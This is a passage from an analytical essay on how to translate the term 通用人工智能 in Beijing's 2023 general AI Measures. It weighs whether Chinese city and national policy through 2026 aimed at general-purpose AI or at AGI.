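The Chinese headings, which Merits & Tree reproduces, do not all favour the same translation.

| Part of the Measures | Chinese heading | Literal meaning | Better translation of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part III | 系统构建大模型等通用人工智能技术体系 | Systematically build a technology system for large models and other general AI | General-purpose AI |
| Part IV | 推动通用人工智能技术创新场景应用 | Promote innovative uses of general AI technology | General-purpose AI |
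| Item 11 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths to general AI | AGI |

The city presents large models as an example of general AI in the heading of Part III. Companies already had large models in 2023, but nobody had AGI. Part IV also suggests that the term covered existing technology, because the city wanted government offices to start using general AI to answer questions and handle complaints. The term could still mean AGI, since both headings refer to general AI *technology*, which might mean tools developed on the way to AGI, but that would be a strained way to describe a chatbot on a government help desk.

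Other usage from 2023 also favours the translation "general-purpose". In the same issue that covers the Measures, Merits & Tree uses 通用人工智能 for systems that people can use and adapt for a wide range of tasks, a concept from the European Union's draft AI Act. In English, the Act calls this "general-purpose AI".

Even the English "AGI" did not always mean human-level AI. The city's translation refers to an "AGI sector" that already existed and urgently needed compute. Jin reported in June 2023 that Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had issued their policies amid the "rapid development of artificial general intelligence". Both must have meant products like ChatGPT.

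Item 11 differs in calling for a search for new paths to general AI, which the city would not have needed for a technology it was about to install in its own offices. The paths it lists also resemble those described by Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), Huang names three routes to AGI: models built on big data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation. Items 7 to 10 of the Measures deal with large models, and item 11 adds embodied and brain-inspired AI.

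The heading of item 11 could refer to AGI, but the Chinese can also mean new ways of building versatile AI. The Beijing Municipal Government's February 2025 plan for embodied AI, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, makes the AGI reading more likely. In its opening line, officials describe embodied AI as an important technical path to "realising" (实现) general AI. They are unlikely to have written this about technology that millions of people already had on their phones.

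"General-purpose AI" is therefore the better translation for most of the document, and "AGI" for item 11. The Chinese term is loose enough for both. Liu Yongmou (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, argues that technical writing on general AI has no consistent definition or measure of it. Heide notes that the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, defined general AI as AI with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. This definition requires more than a chatbot that can do many tasks, but it does not require AI to match people.

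### The case for ambition

Heide argues that the Beijing documents and the Politburo's April readout together mark a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind pursue. Both companies aim to build AGI. The city's support for large models, pooled compute and research on reasoning fits that shift well. But Heide's claim is about technology, and a government can adopt OpenAI's methods without sharing its goal. Beijing also had a simpler motive, since it had promised in February to help local companies match ChatGPT.

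Hannas and colleagues give more weight to item 11. They argue that many American and European companies expect to reach AGI through large language models, while Chinese scientists and officials are also backing other routes. The Measures come first in their timeline of official support for embodied AI. This is good evidence that the city took AGI seriously as a research subject, but weaker evidence of how much it was willing to spend on it. Even the 2025 embodied AI plan sets mostly industrial targets for 2027. These include at least 50 core companies, at least 50 mass-produced products and more than 10,000 units made, and a company could contribute to all three with robots that each do one job.

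Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, goes further. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Johnson calls the Measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable objective. Johnson places them in a longer sequence:

- In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, included theory for general AI in its national plan.
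- In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI research.
- In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with municipal and ministry support.
- In 2023 Beijing issued the Measures, and other provinces followed with general AI programmes.
- In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy, which Johnson says turned AGI-linked goals into national benchmarks.

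The Measures can fairly be called "systematic", since their 21 items range from chips to ethics training. Calling AGI an "achievable objective" is harder to defend, because the city set no date for reaching it and proposed no test for recognising it, although it set a precise target for industrial output in the Implementation Plan. Item 11 commits the city to exploring paths to AGI, which officials can do without believing that any of them will soon succeed.

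The later part of Johnson's sequence has a bigger problem, because the passages Johnson quotes from the 2025 "AI+" policy concern agents, smart devices and scientific models, and none contains the term 通用人工智能. Johnson says the policy in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but then calls the capabilities it covers "AGI-adjacent". If AGI-adjacent technology counts as AGI, almost any policy that promotes advanced AI is an AGI policy. Johnson's earlier evidence is uneven too, since Xi did not use the term in the 2018 speech and Johnson infers the ambition from Xi's call for breakthroughs.

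### The case against

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case to be better, especially on government policy. Three of the Skeptic's arguments are relevant to the Measures.

Items 12 to 17 of the Measures emphasise ordinary applications such as healthcare, government services and driving. This emphasis, which has also been noted in other local general AI policies, is weak evidence against an ambition to build AGI. OpenAI sells office tools and coding assistants while also pursuing AGI.

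The Skeptic also points to an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, a couple of months after the Politburo's readout. It referred to the meeting and described general AI as AI that can do multiple tasks, unlike specialised AI. Party newspapers often clarify what the leadership means by a new term, so this is better evidence. But they do not always agree, as the Economic Daily's more demanding definition suggests. In February 2025 the People's Daily itself published an article by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, describing a transition from "weak AI to strong AI".

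Officials probably did not expect AGI to transform the world within a few years. The strongest evidence is the small amount of computing power they planned for it. When the industry ministry invited proposals on "AGI", the projects it described involved data centres with only 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train large models, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. Officials also treated AGI as one promising industry among many. The ministry grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and Beijing's future industries plan lists general AI as one of 20 industries, in the same section as the metaverse and 6G.

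The figure of 1,024 is now a poor guide to China's plans. Beijing's public computing platform alone had far more capacity by March 2025, and the city has since announced a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips. ChinaTalk had named a radical concentration of resources, along with a change of tone in public statements, as a possible sign that China was starting to race. The new cluster meets part of that test. However, a large shared cluster can serve hundreds of companies running chatbots as easily as one laboratory training a frontier model, so the city's purpose cannot be inferred from its size alone.

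*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) says Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy quickly than about AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a large national project to build AGI and doubt that China's top leaders see AGI as a desirable goal.

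Johnson replies that adoption and frontier research reinforce each other, since widespread use brings revenue and political support, and research supplies domestic technology that makes China less dependent on others. The city of Beijing's 2024 "AI+" plan gives this argument some support. In it, officials say they will use applications to improve large models. They aimed for three to five advanced foundation models by the end of 2025, along with 100 models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories.

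Promoting AI adoption is compatible with AGI ambitions but does not show that China has them, because a government interested only in growth would also want better models and more users. Evidence of AGI ambitions has to come from commitments that would make little sense without them. Item 11 is the best candidate in the Measures, particularly its support for basic theory, but the known funding programmes that followed are mostly for compute, data and applications.

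The two sides are also partly answering different questions. ChinaTalk asks whether officials believe AI will probably surpass people within years and are racing to build it. Johnson asks whether AGI is among the state's goals. A government could want AGI eventually and pay for some research on it while still thinking it is decades away, and Item 11 fits that position.

### Does the city speak for the country?

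Johnson uses "Beijing" to mean the national government in the title phrase "Beijing's AI Strategy", but to mean the city when calling Beijing the frontrunner in making AGI a policy goal. Readers can easily confuse the city's policy with the national government's.

The city has close ties to national policy. In the opening of its draft Implementation Plan, the Beijing municipal government says it is carrying out national decisions on AI, but those decisions concern "new-generation AI", the 2017 plan's broad label for the field, rather than general AI. According to Johnson, the national science and education ministries also backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, so the city was not pursuing general AI alone.

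Chinese leaders often let local governments try a policy before extending it nationwide, and Johnson describes local general AI programmes as testbeds for this. Embodied AI is the best example. Beijing included it in item 11 of the Measures in May 2023 and opened a humanoid robot centre that November. The centre became a joint national and local institution in October 2024, according to Hannas and colleagues. The premier included embodied AI in the national government's annual work report in March 2025.

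The city may well have helped to put embodied AI on the national agenda, but coming first is weak evidence of influence. The industry ministry published its own guidance on humanoid robots the day after Beijing's centre opened, and a conference in Shanghai had made embodied AI a major theme that July. The same caution applies to Concordia AI's suggestion that local safety provisions may foreshadow national ones.

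Cities also copy the central government's language. Beijing put "general AI" in the title of the Measures about a month after the Politburo used the term. When "AI+" became the national slogan in 2024, the city issued an "AI+" plan within months. The sub-centre's 2025 draft also has "AI+" in its title, and it cites the State Council's "AI+" policy before any city policy. Local officials have good reasons to copy the language whatever they think of the technology.

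The title of the Measures therefore reveals little about what national leaders wanted. Item 11 is more informative. It covers agents, robots and brain-inspired systems, none of which the Politburo mentioned in its one sentence on general AI. The city must have taken those ideas from elsewhere, most likely its own research institutes. In its brochure, carried by the World Robot Conference, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence invites researchers to help create "general agents" (通用智能体), the first path listed in item 11. This makes the item better evidence of what Beijing's scientists hoped to build than of what the Politburo had decided.

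### Evidence since 2023

Other provinces soon adopted the term. Anhui, in eastern China, published a three-year general AI plan and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams. Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres, held a contest that drew over 120 companies. Both competitions were for *applying* general AI, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up projects in the province. Johnson presents them as part of the pursuit of AGI, but they support the general-purpose reading and look much like ordinary efforts to attract business. Shanghai's April 2025 call for research is closer to item 11. It divides general AI into fields that include embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence, which suggests that Shanghai, too, was looking beyond existing large models.

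That same month the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi told members China's AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications" and that winning superiority in AI would require breakthroughs in basic theory. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, hosted a *Forum* on the session, in which Loke takes the emphasis on applications as confirmation that China thinks it can win through adoption. Helen Toner of CSET notes there that the readout mentions neither AGI nor general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thinks policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards.

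The session supports the adoption-first reading, though less strongly than it may seem. Toner notes that the readout also omits large language models, which the government was clearly promoting and regulating. The omission of AGI therefore does not prove a lack of interest, and it does not amount to the "tacit endorsement" of AGI that Johnson finds in it.

The term "general AI" appeared again in March 2026 in the national Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities through 2030. The plan, as quoted in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, encourages innovation in agents, embodied AI and other technologies, then calls for exploring development paths for general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). This wording closely resembles the heading of item 11 of the Measures (探索通用人工智能新路径), and both texts name some of the same technologies. The national drafters may have borrowed from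 the city's text, or both may have used language common among Chinese AI researchers.

Specialists still disagree on the translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes "artificial general intelligence", while Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI". But Costigan still treats the phrase as a modest reference to AGI and a sign of a long-term goal, because it appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report. That seems right, and the phrase favours the AGI reading because a government explores paths to something it does not yet have. However, the post's title exaggerates the commitment. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and much of the plan's AI policy concerns industry, compute and data.

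Beijing's municipal industrial plan of July 2026, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, does not use the term 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence). The city still wants world-leading foundation models and "high-performance general agents", so it has not lowered its technical ambitions. The Beijing institute uses "general agent" to mean a system with core human cognitive abilities, but by 2026 the phrase could equally describe a commercial assistant that handles many kinds of office work. The plan's next sentence suggests the commercial meaning, because it sets a target of over 90% adoption by 2030 for agents, smart devices and similar products.

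Beijing's 2023 future industries plan listed general AI first. The 2026 plan lists AI among the industries the city wants to expand now, and its future industries include embodied robots, quantum technology and fusion energy but not general AI. This change would make sense if city officials had mainly used "general AI" to mean large models, which had since become an established business.
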